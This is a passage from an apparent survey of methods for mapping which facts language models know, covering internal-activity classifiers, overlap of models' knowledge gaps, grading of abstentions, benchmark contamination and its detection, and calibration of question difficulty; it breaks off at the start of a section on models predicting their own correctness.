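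A classifier can use the target's internal activity to predict whether it knows a fact before it writes anything. Aijaz and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal activity of three of the models as they finished reading a question, to separate known facts from facts on which all eight answers were wrong. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random known fact a higher score than a random unknown one. A useless classifier has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The best results were 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. Predicting from the length of the question or the popularity of the subject alone gave an AUC of at most 0.60.

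These tests left out the weak facts and used equal numbers of known and unknown ones, which makes the task easier than labelling the whole list. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 85% of the known facts and 85% of the unknown ones, roughly what an AUC of 0.92 implies, and the target knows 100 of 1,000 facts. The classifier would label 780 facts unknown, and 98% of those labels would be correct. It would label the other 220 known, but the target would know only 85 of them (39%). The classifier is therefore useful for finding facts that need no further questions, but its list of what the target knows would be unreliable.

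### Comparing the maps

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, by Aijaz and colleagues, reports that models from different families had a Jaccard index of 0.75 to 0.91 for the facts they lacked, but only 0.16 to 0.61 for the facts they knew. Much of the contrast comes from the sizes of the sets. In Arabic, Gemma-4-31B lacked 83% of the facts and gpt-oss-120B lacked 75%. Two unrelated models with those rates would both lack about 62% of the facts, and at least one would lack about 96%, giving an index of 0.65 by chance. Gemma and gpt-oss knew only about 13% and 15% of the facts, so chance alone would give their known sets an index of 0.07.

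By that standard, the title is misleading. The overlap in unknown facts was 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would produce, and the overlap in known facts was 5 to 12 times. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that, relative to chance, models share knowledge more strongly than ignorance. They emphasise the absolute figures because those determine whether one model's map is useful for another. The shared list may also add a little to the overlap in unknown facts, since a badly written question makes a fact look unknown to every target.

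When one model's list of unknown facts was used to predict another's, 76–99% of the listed facts were also unknown to the second model. This precision was 4 to 22 percentage points higher than calling every fact unknown would have given. A list with high precision can still wrongly include many facts that the target can produce. In an invented example, a target lacks 750 of 1,000 facts, and another model's map lists 800 as unknown, including 700 of those 750. The precision is 87.5%, but the list also includes 100 of the 250 facts (40%) that the target can at least sometimes produce. A borrowed map can suggest where to expect gaps, but it is a bad guide to what the new model knows.

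About 2% of the facts labelled unknown for the larger Gemma model were not labelled unknown for the smaller one. Perhaps half of these exceptions are noise, because about 1% of the smaller model's unknown labels changed when Aijaz and colleagues tested it again.

All these results come from two languages, five open models and one cultural domain, which was chosen because its facts are obscure. On better-known facts, the unknown sets would be smaller and chance would produce less overlap between them. The commercial models that people use most might also have quite different gaps.

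### Why a known fact can look unknown

Calderon and colleagues found that leading models fail to recall many facts that they can produce when given the passage that precedes them. A map based only on plain questions would not distinguish these encoded facts from ones the target never learned.

The wording of a plain question mattered less than the experiment on invented capitals might suggest. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's text with more natural ones and found no significant difference in overall results in any of 104 tests. A model may still have answered questions about some facts correctly with one wording and incorrectly with the other.

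The direction of the question mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question asked for the item that came later in the text, but 74% when it asked for the earlier one. In multiple-choice form, questions about the earlier item were no harder than questions about the later one. Multiple choice can therefore reveal a link that a model fails to recall unaided, if the tester accounts for lucky guesses.

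Facts from less popular pages were much harder to recall, even when the model had encoded them. Calderon and colleagues compared the most-read fifth of their Wikipedia pages with the least-read fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-read pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read pages. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-read pages and 63.3% of those from the least-read pages.

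The Arab-culture map covers mostly rare facts, so some of those it marks as unknown are probably stored but hard to recall. But the models it covers are smaller than Gemini-3-Pro, and small models do lack some facts entirely. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the share of facts that a model had neither encoded nor could work out fell from 85% for the smallest Gemma3 model to 23% for the largest. Running their encoding test on a sample of the Arab-culture facts would give a better estimate of how many are missing.

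Gemma-4-12B knew 10.0% of the Arab-culture facts when asked in English and 6.5% when asked in Arabic, so some facts must be labeled as known in English but not in Arabic. Grading can account for part of such a difference, as with the missing alternative names in Aijaz and colleagues' pilot. They later took extra names for 174,310 facts from Wikipedia's interlanguage links and redirects, and had GLM-5.2 supply others.

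Internal classifiers can also be less accurate in some languages. Xiao and colleagues trained one on Qwen2.5-7B to recognise questions based on false assumptions, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" The classifier trained on English questions was about 89% accurate in English but 79% in Khmer, even when it used the part of the network where such classifiers transferred best between languages.

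When Calderon and colleagues turned reasoning on, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3 could recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helps partly because the model writes out related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers then turned reasoning off again and gave the model the facts from that list, leaving out any statement that gave the answer away. The model again named the right king.

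Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On one set of questions, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered correctly in 71.1% of cases when all the facts in its reasoning were true, and in 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of this gap arises because harder questions produce both more false claims in the reasoning and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

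Aijaz and colleagues found much smaller gains from reasoning. In Arabic, reasoning raised the share of facts Gemma-4-12B knew from 6.5% to 9.0%. Raising gpt-oss-120B's effort setting from low to high made its reasoning about 20 times as long, but the share of facts it knew in Arabic rose only from 11.5% to 16.1%. In English, the high setting did slightly worse than the medium one. Nearly half of the high-effort attempts ran out of space before reaching an answer, so the results at that setting are uncertain.

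The two sets of findings are compatible if the models lack many of the Arab-culture facts, since reasoning would then have little to retrieve. But the models may also have reasoned badly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not, by default, recall facts as well as they could. Prompting them to think step by step helped, as did further training. Before calling a fact missing, a tester should at least repeat the question with reasoning on, and record the two results separately because a correct answer after reasoning may be an educated guess.

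A model can know a fact and still not give it as an answer, even when the tester asks many times. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The model gave "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, a probability of 76%, and "Volvo" about 1%. In 1,000 attempts, it never produced the exact answer in the key, "Volvo Buses". Yet a classifier using the model's internal states ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second. A tester who took only eight samples would almost certainly mark this fact as unknown.

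Across the three models, the internal classifier found 40% more knowledge on average than the best measure based on the models' output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so a tester could not correct every map by adding the same percentage.

Using the classifier to choose among the 1,000 answers to each question also raised accuracy, from 21.2% for the models' greedy answers to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates wherever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%. By this measure, the models could recognise the correct answer to about 8% of the questions without producing it in 1,000 attempts. The questions were difficult, and the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Training such a classifier is also impossible when a model's internal activity is private.

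Showing the target an answer and asking whether it is true came closer to the internal classifier than any other measure based on output. But when Gekhman, Yona and colleagues used this method to pick out unknown facts, the trained model could answer more of them than of the facts picked out by repeated sampling. Sampling is therefore the better test of which answers a target can give, while checking proposed answers is better for detecting knowledge it may have but not express.

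### Wrong guesses and admissions of ignorance

A fact can be marked unknown because the target gives wrong answers or because it declines to answer. The AA-Omniscience test, from the firm Artificial Analysis, records the two separately. An automated examiner based on GPT-5 wrote the test's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

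The examiner also revised or removed faulty questions. Many cases could answer a draft question about which case had addressed "remoteness of damage" in contract law, so the examiner narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about when the documentation for a version of Python was last changed, because the answer depended on one source.

The developers also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the test was hard enough, so the scores, like AutoBencher's results, do not estimate how much a model knows in general. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording may favour related models and that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

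Each target answers every question once, without tools. Its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. One answer per question is enough for a total score, which hardly changed over ten repetitions, but not for labelling individual facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies with each grade, the main measures are:

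- **Accuracy:** *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).
- **Hallucination rate:** *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), the share of wrong answers among the questions the target did not get right.
- **Omniscience Index:** 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

Two targets that know equally much can have very different results, as this invented example shows:

| | Frequent guesser | Cautious target |
|---|---|---|
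| Correct | 400 | 400 |
| Incorrect | 540 | 180 |
| Not attempted | 60 | 420 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 90% | 30% |
| Omniscience Index | −14 | 22 |

When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that counting only correct answers encourages developers to build models that attempt everything. The index also has a weakness, because a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first results.

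A model's hallucination rate says little about how much it knows. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 67% of questions answered correctly. Its index of 43 implies that it answered about 24% of questions wrongly. That is roughly 73% of the questions it did not get right, which is its hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

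Accuracy and hallucination rate can change independently from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. A map that records only correct answers would miss most of this change, which matters a lot to anyone relying on the model.

How a study grades abstentions can also change the map. Suppose a target answers a question correctly once and says "I don't know" seven times. Calderon and colleagues leave out replies that do not attempt an answer, so they would score the target 1 out of 1, which passes their threshold for that question. Aijaz and colleagues count an admission of ignorance as not correct, so they would score it 1 out of 8 and classify the fact as unknown.

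Aijaz and colleagues checked for replies that contained the right answer but expressed doubt, which affected at most 0.21% of the unknown facts. But a plain "I don't know" contains no answer to check, and such replies can be common. Qwen3.6-35B expressed doubt at least once on 70.1% of its unknown facts in Arabic and 21.4% in English.

The simplest precaution is to record how many replies were correct, partly correct, wrong or declined for each fact, along with the instructions the target received. Anyone can then apply either rule. Asking the target again for a best guess on the questions it declined would show how many it could have answered.

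## Contamination, and how it differs from knowing the fact

A target can also answer correctly because its training data included the test question, or the answer in test form. This is called contamination, and it makes the target's score too high as a measure of what it knows. A knowledge map therefore needs to distinguish facts the target learned elsewhere from answers it learned from the test.

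Suppose one target was trained on an encyclopedia article saying that the Swedish warship Vasa sank on its first voyage in 1628. It can give the year, and it can probably name the ship from a description of the sinking. Another target was trained on a quiz page with the line "In what year did the warship Vasa sink? 1628". It may repeat the answer whenever it is given those words but fail if the tester asks when the Vasa went down. The map should record the fact as known to the first target but not to the second.

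*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination by the remedies that fail to stop it. One of its five types is exposure to a test's source documents, which can happen even when the questions are kept secret. But the paper counts earlier access as contamination only if it lets a model reach its score without the ability the test is meant to measure. A knowledge map measures what the target model learned from its training data, so by that rule exposure to the quiz page is contamination, while exposure to the encyclopedia is not.

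### What models learn from facts and from test items

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and inserted chosen texts into the training data up to 256 times. In the smaller of its two training sets, one copy of a test item was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions. But models could fail on memorised items in a new format. The language puzzles in WinoGrande can be set as multiple choice or as a blank to fill. Models trained on the multiple-choice version of a puzzle did worse on the fill-in version than on puzzles they had never seen.

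Biographies gave a different result. When the inserted copies varied in wording, the models could supply personal details in response to new kinds of prompts. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model did better after many varied copies than after many exact ones. However, a model trained on paraphrases of MMLU test questions still failed the original questions.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events and describe them in news articles, blog posts and other styles. They trained models on these documents and then asked about the events. Training on structured lists of the facts improved accuracy less than training on the varied documents. They kept the invented text to 5% of each training batch, because at 50% or more the models seemed only to memorise it word for word.

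Memorised facts can become usable later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorised pairs of names joined only by a meaningless token. After training on ordinary prompts about a small subset of the pairs, they could answer ordinary prompts about the rest. A fact that looks like a memorised pair in one version of a target model may therefore count as known in the next.

A target model can also fail a reworded question without contamination. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, the model that failed the list format had been trained only on plain statements, not on test questions. When they replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the statement format produces, its accuracy on the list format rose from 0% to 96%, which shows that it had learned the facts but could not retrieve them in the list format.

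Even when a target properly learns a fact from a leaked question, the leak can make the overall score misleading. Suppose a tester samples 1,000 facts from a list of 100,000, and the target knows 400 of them. Then 200 of the questions leak, including 120 that the target could not answer, and its next version learns 100 of those. The score rises from 40% to 50%, but knowledge of the whole list rises only from 40% to 40.1%. The map correctly records the 100 newly learned facts, but it overestimates the target's knowledge of the 99,000 unsampled facts because the sample no longer represents them.

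### How generated questions become contaminated

An examiner model that writes questions from memory was probably trained on the public tests, and it may repeat one of their questions as if it were new. If the target model was trained on the same test, the question is contaminated. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends checking for this whenever a language model generates test items.

Public test items are common on the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for MMLU questions online and classed 13.8% as contaminated. The figure reached 66.7% in the worst-affected subject. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) traced how such items reach web text. Some tests take their questions from the web, online quizzes copy others, and blogs and papers quote them as examples. Most of the matches included both the question and the answer. Familiarity with public tests may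 explain why some models in Yuan and colleagues' experiments looked weaker on generated tests than on human-made ones.

New questions can leak into training data after they are published. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the model's developers had used to report its performance. The developers have since corrected this.

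Testing the examiner on its own questions has a similar effect, even if nobody has trained it on them. In *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026), ChatGPT wrote 25 engineering questions and then answered them. The researchers concede that the questions may reflect patterns in ChatGPT's training data, and suggest that this may be why Gemini did poorly. Aijaz and colleagues avoided the problem by not testing the model that wrote their questions.

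*SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand video, kept its question writer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, among the models tested but limited its influence. Gemini filled in fixed templates, and the right and wrong answers came from human annotations. Four models, including Gemini, also tried each question without the video, and the developers removed questions that Gemini and at least one other model got right. A knowledge map can also use templates and outside answers, but it cannot use that filter because it would remove the facts the models know.

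Finally, a target can find an answer during the test itself. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a property of each test run, so a clean set of questions doesn't prevent it. They reject telling the model not to search as a safeguard, because that works only if the model follows the instruction. For a knowledge map, the tester should switch off search and other tools. With a commercial model, the tester may be unable to rule out that the provider has added its own search step.

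### Training on the examiner's output

Developers often train one model on text written by another, which is called distillation. An early example is Vicuna-13B, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) lists distillation among the ways that even access-controlled test questions can reach a new model, but does not estimate how often this happens. Few developers say which models they distilled from, so a tester usually cannot rule out this kind of contamination.

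*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured one effect of distillation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model (a "student") on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students in pairs, comparing their responses to open-ended requests.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60%, while Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher, so the student's advantage is 20%. The leakage score is the average advantage of the two students in a pair. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini based on Mistral-7B, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

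| Relation between teacher and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias was close to zero between students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. Much of it came from style. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

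These results concern grading, and no student took a test that its teacher had written. The self-bias studies by Yuan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues do cover question-writing, but they tested models on their own questions rather than their teachers'. The leakage scores are therefore a poor guide to how much a knowledge map would overstate what a distilled target knows. Style should have little effect if the grader only compares a short answer with a key.

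Distillation could still affect a map in other ways. The target may have learned the examiner's mistakes, which then match the answer key. It may also have trained on quiz questions the examiner wrote. Examiners tend to return to the same famous facts, so some of those questions could reappear in the test almost word for word, even if nobody had published them.

Students can also pick up habits unrelated to the training task. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), students trained only on their teachers' answers to ordinary tasks, with no opinion questions, took on the teachers' value preferences. A habit of choosing certain numbers may explain part of this, because one task had two numbered options and some teachers chose "1" far too often or too rarely. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the preferences also passed to students through MMLU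 questions, where the teachers' choice of options had changed much less.

### Detecting contamination

The usual check for contamination, overlap search, looks for long runs of identical words or characters in the test and the training data, so it misses reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' filters on pairs of training texts and test items that posed essentially the same programming problem. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% for one test and 0.6% for another.

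That failure matters less for facts than for programming. A training text that gives the date of the Vasa's sinking in different words is a legitimate source of knowledge, so there is no reason to filter it out. But a text that contains a reworded quiz question and its answer is still a problem.

Testers rarely have the target's training data, but they can compare new questions with known public tests. Search tools that allow for different wording help. One such tool, *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), lists 36 apparent matches to test items that exact search had missed. Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model to find similar texts and a language model to judge them. The language model flagged at least 96% of the pairs that people had marked as equivalent or identical, and at most 5.5% of those they had marked as different.

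In a reconstruction test, a tester hides part of a test item and asks the target to restore it. If the missing part is hard to guess, success suggests the target has seen the item. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* found signs of memorisation for 72.5% of MMLU questions, about five times the share that its web search classed as contaminated. The two checks measure different things, so neither figure is a reliable count of the questions a particular target has memorised.

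**Question order.** If a model assigns a higher probability to a test file in its published order than in shuffled orders, it was probably trained on that file. This is a sound statistical test, but *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that it misses paraphrases and items that leaked one at a time. The method also requires access to the target model's word probabilities.

A target that has memorised a question and its answer should do worse when the question is reworded, but so do many targets that have not. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, a factual test. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the originals and averaged 37.4% across all versions. Yet for 13.9% of the questions, its most common result across the versions (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from its result on the original. Some answers became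 wrong and others became right, even though the researchers had removed the randomness from the model's output. A tester who treated every failed rewording as contamination would therefore get many false positives.

A drop in the average score is better evidence, provided the new questions are as hard as the old ones. *ConStat* (2024) shows that simply comparing averages gives false alarms when the difficulty differs. One way to avoid this is to publish a random half of the questions and keep the rest private. Suppose a later target scores 52% on 1,000 published questions and 45% on 1,000 private ones. The 7-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap shows that the published half leaked, but not which questions the target memorised.

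**Reversal.** One test for a memorised pair is to ask for the ship instead of the year. A correct answer is good evidence that the target knows the fact. A wrong answer is only weak evidence of contamination, because Calderon and colleagues found that most models recall fewer facts in the reverse direction, although they recognise the answers just as well in multiple-choice form.

A tester can check for contamination by keeping most of a question's words but changing what it asks. For example, a question about the year the Vasa sank (1628) can become one about the year salvagers raised it (1961). A target that still answers "1628" may be reacting to familiar wording. *LastingBench* (2025) tried this with questions about supplied passages, changing each question to contradict the original. Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer to 40% of the altered questions from one dataset. Careless reading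 could also produce this result, so the check works best on questions that the target otherwise reads correctly.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination, and that a test which is clean today may leak tomorrow.

### Preventing it, and the cost of recent documents

A target model's training data cannot include questions about events after its training cutoff, the date when that data ends, but stated cutoffs are not always exact. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a project on generating research ideas, asked five models about ten papers published after its chosen date. It found no reliable recall, but its developers say this does not prove that every model was unaware of every paper.

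Some researchers look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on material from before and after its training cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the result depends on the form of the question. A language model wrote 1,643 questions from dated mathematics and physics papers, and eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. On fill-in-the-blank questions drawn from the abstracts of dated papers in the same fields and graded by a language model, all six models tested scored 0.7 to 5.3 points lower after the cutoff. The 1,643 questions each needed at least five steps of reasoning, so remembering a paper may have helped little.

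Zhang and colleagues' experiment with multiple-choice questions on news events from Wikipedia is closer to a knowledge map. GPT-4o mini scored 7.6 points lower on events after its cutoff than on earlier ones. After another model reworded the questions, the gap was 5.0 points. Zhang and colleagues warn that the lack of a drop does not rule out contamination.

For a knowledge map, a drop is also weak evidence of contamination, because a target should know more about events before its cutoff, which it could have read about. The drop in the Wikipedia result was surprisingly small. The questions may have been easy to guess, or the models may have known few of the earlier events.

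The larger problem with recent documents is that questions drawn from them test the wrong facts. If a target's training ended in January, questions about March can't measure what it learned before then. Questions about the last few months before the cutoff are little better, since those facts had less time to be repeated across the web. A target could do badly on them and still have learned a great deal about the nineteenth century.

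Recent facts are more useful for measuring lucky guesses. Suppose a target gets 6% of questions about later events right and 40% of similar questions about older facts. If it guesses equally well on the older facts it does not know, the share *k* that it knows satisfies *k* + 0.06 × (1 − *k*) = 0.40, so *k* is about 36%. Using the same kinds of question for both sets makes this assumption of equal guessing more likely to hold.

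To make the map, the tester needs new questions about old facts. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) generated new problems in machine learning and finance from existing sources. In a reconstruction test, three models restored missing parts of these problems much less often than those of older public tests. New wording prevents a target from relying on a memorised question but still lets it use what it learned from the source.

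Keeping the questions private works better for knowledge maps than for most tests. Angulo and colleagues point out that secrecy stops only direct leaks of the questions, and that a model may still have read the documents behind them. This isn't a problem for a knowledge map, because the tester wants to measure what the model learned from those documents. Secrecy also keeps the sample representative, as long as the tester hides which facts were chosen as well as how the questions are worded. A list as long as Aijaz and colleagues', which has 791,060 facts, could supply a new random sample of 1,000 for each of several hundred tests.

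## Calibrating difficulty and predictions of correctness

Testing a random sample from a list shows how much of the list the target knows, but leaves most of the individual facts untested. Accurate predictions could fill part of that gap and help the examiner choose better questions. Before asking a question, the examiner can estimate how hard it is for models in general and how likely this particular target is to answer it correctly. These estimates can easily differ. A question about local politics in São Paulo may be hard for most models but easy for one trained mainly on Portuguese text.

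### A scale for difficulty

Exam designers measure difficulty with item response theory, which places questions and test-takers on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a*, called discrimination, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same *a*. Another version adds a minimum for lucky guesses.

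Suppose *a* is 1, the target's ability is 0 and a question's difficulty is 1. The target has a 27% chance of answering correctly, but an examiner that rates the difficulty at −1 predicts a 73% chance. If the examiner makes the same mistake on 100 such questions, it will predict about 73 correct answers, and the target will give about 27. A tester who uses the examiner's ratings will then estimate the target's ability at −2, because a test-taker at that level correctly answers 27% of questions with a difficulty of −1.

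If an examiner rates every question two points too easy, the questions are still in the right order and the mistake is easy to fix. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so a few dozen graded answers from a model of known ability would reveal the offset. No single correction will help if the examiner has the questions in the wrong order.

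Item response theory suits skills better than facts. It makes the same prediction for any two models of equal ability, but Aijaz and colleagues found that models from different families often know different facts. A predicted probability of 50% could also mean either that half the models at that ability level always know the fact or that each of them gets it right half the time. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) treats difficulty for people and a model's own success rate over repeated attempts as separate quantities. The labels known, weak and unknown reflect only the model's success rate.

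### Do strong models misjudge what is hard?

People who know something well often struggle to imagine not knowing it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. If language models have the same problem, a strong examiner will underestimate how hard questions are for a weaker target. Three recent studies bear on this, but all three used human students as the weaker answerers, so they are only indirect evidence about weaker models.

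In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from an American medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the SAT. They gave the models the correct answers. The ratings' average rank correlation with students' results was only 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. Ratings from the stronger models also clustered towards the easy end.

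In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) found the same bias using 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. All ten models rated the questions too easy on average. On a scale of 1 to 10, most models were off by about one point and OpenAI's o3 by three. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a smaller typical error than any model's ratings, but it would not have ranked the questions.

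In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort reading and writing questions into easy, medium and hard. The test set contained 65 questions that students had found hard, and the models labelled them like this:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13 | 37 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 34 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 37 | 28 | 0 |
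| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 25 | 3 |

GPT-5 labeled none of the hard questions as hard. Its labels still had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true levels, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1, so it got much of the difficulty order right even though the levels it assigned were badly wrong. This study does not independently confirm the one by Li and colleagues, because the two teams share three members and apparently used many of the same questions. Both ran tests on 1,338 reading and writing questions without figures.

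Adding a constant to a model's ratings can remove even a large offset. When Brant and colleagues did this for o3, its typical error fell from 3.5 points to 1.8, while its rank correlation stayed at 0.21. The correction helped the other nine models less, and their ratings fell within one point of the truth less often than before. Even after correction, the lowest typical error was 1.6 points, compared with 1.2 for always guessing the average.

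The curse of knowledge explains only part of this. In the study by Li and colleagues, some of the weakest models had the lowest average correlations, at 0.04 for Llama2-7B and 0.10 for Llama2-13B. GPT-5 got 95% of the medical questions right and also best predicted which ones students found hard (0.36). On SAT mathematics it was among the worst, at 0.25, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-32B reached 0.56. A model seems to need some ability to judge difficulty, but beyond that point more ability may help or hurt.

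Models and students often struggle with different questions. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. Telling a model to answer like a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. A tester therefore shouldn't use how hard people find questions to predict which ones a model will miss.

Having weaker models answer the questions may predict difficulty better than asking a strong model to judge it. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play pupils of different abilities in a simulated class, then fitted an item response theory model to their answers. In mathematics, the results correlated with the success rates of real American pupils at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Gemma models, which were weaker at mathematics,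 gave better predictions than Llama and Qwen models.

### Difficulty for other models

*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well strong models predict which questions other language models find difficult. The researchers used the recorded answers of 3,811 to 5,000 language models to fit a Rasch difficulty for each question in three public tests. Two strong models then predicted the difficulties after seeing ten examples. For comparison, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a small older model, on the difficulties of the other questions in each test. The figures below are *R*², the share of the variation in difficulty that the predictions explain. Guessing the average difficulty for every question scores about 0, and a negative figure means the predictions were less accurate than that.

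| Predictor | Arithmetic word problems | Logic puzzles | Pronoun puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| RoBERTa, trained on difficulties | 0.36 | 0.65 | −0.04 |

A small model with the right records did as well as Gemini on the word problems and far better on the logic puzzles. None of the three did well on the pronoun puzzles, where even human annotators agreed with the measured order on only 73% of pairs.

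These tests measure reasoning, and results for factual recall may differ. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, had a model rate the difficulty of questions in five large benchmarks. On four of them, the ratings explained only 7–42% of the differences between questions, while estimates of how well each AI system would do explained 69–91% of the differences between systems. This contrast did not appear on the fifth, a benchmark of fact-recall questions. This may be because a model can judge how obscure a fact is more easily than where a chain of reasoning will go wrong. One benchmark can't settle the matter, but this is the one most like a knowledge map.

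Results from other models are a safer guide to difficulty than any rating. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found that the average accuracy of other models identified which of two visual skills was harder for a given model in 94% of cases. That figure is for whole skills, and the difficulty of individual facts will be less predictable.

Measured difficulty can also mislead, because a question with a wrong answer key looks very hard. Cui and colleagues had a language model propose reasons why some word problems were harder than others, and one was that the recorded answer was faulty. The problems this applied to, about 1% of those tested, were on average 3.7 points harder on the Rasch scale than the rest, enough to cut a 90% chance of success to 18%.

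### Predicting this target's answers

A prediction of correctness is calibrated if the target gets about 70% right on questions with a predicted chance of 70%, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester puts questions with similar predictions into groups, finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the groups' sizes:

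ECE = Σ (*nᵢ* / *N*) × |predicted rate*ᵢ* − actual rate*ᵢ*|

Here *nᵢ* is the number of questions in group *i* and *N* is the total. Suppose an examiner makes predictions for 1,000 questions:

| Predicted chance | Questions | Correct answers | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 30 | 10% | 10 points |
| 50% | 300 | 90 | 30% | 20 points |
| 90% | 400 | 280 | 70% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 17 percentage points, or 0.17. The examiner predicted 570 correct answers, and the target gave 400.

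The predictions are still useful, because the target did better where the examiner expected it to. Their AUC, which measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, is 0.79. Replacing the three predictions with 10%, 30% and 70% would reduce the calibration error to zero and leave the AUC unchanged. Both measures are necessary, because predicting 40% for every question would also give zero calibration error, but the AUC would be 0.5 and the predictions wouldn't indicate which facts the target knows.

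### Does the target have inside information?

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to test whether a model can predict the correctness of its own answers better than another model can. They trained each model on records of which MMLU questions it had answered correctly, and on the same records for the other model. Each then predicted success on new questions, with and without seeing the answer.

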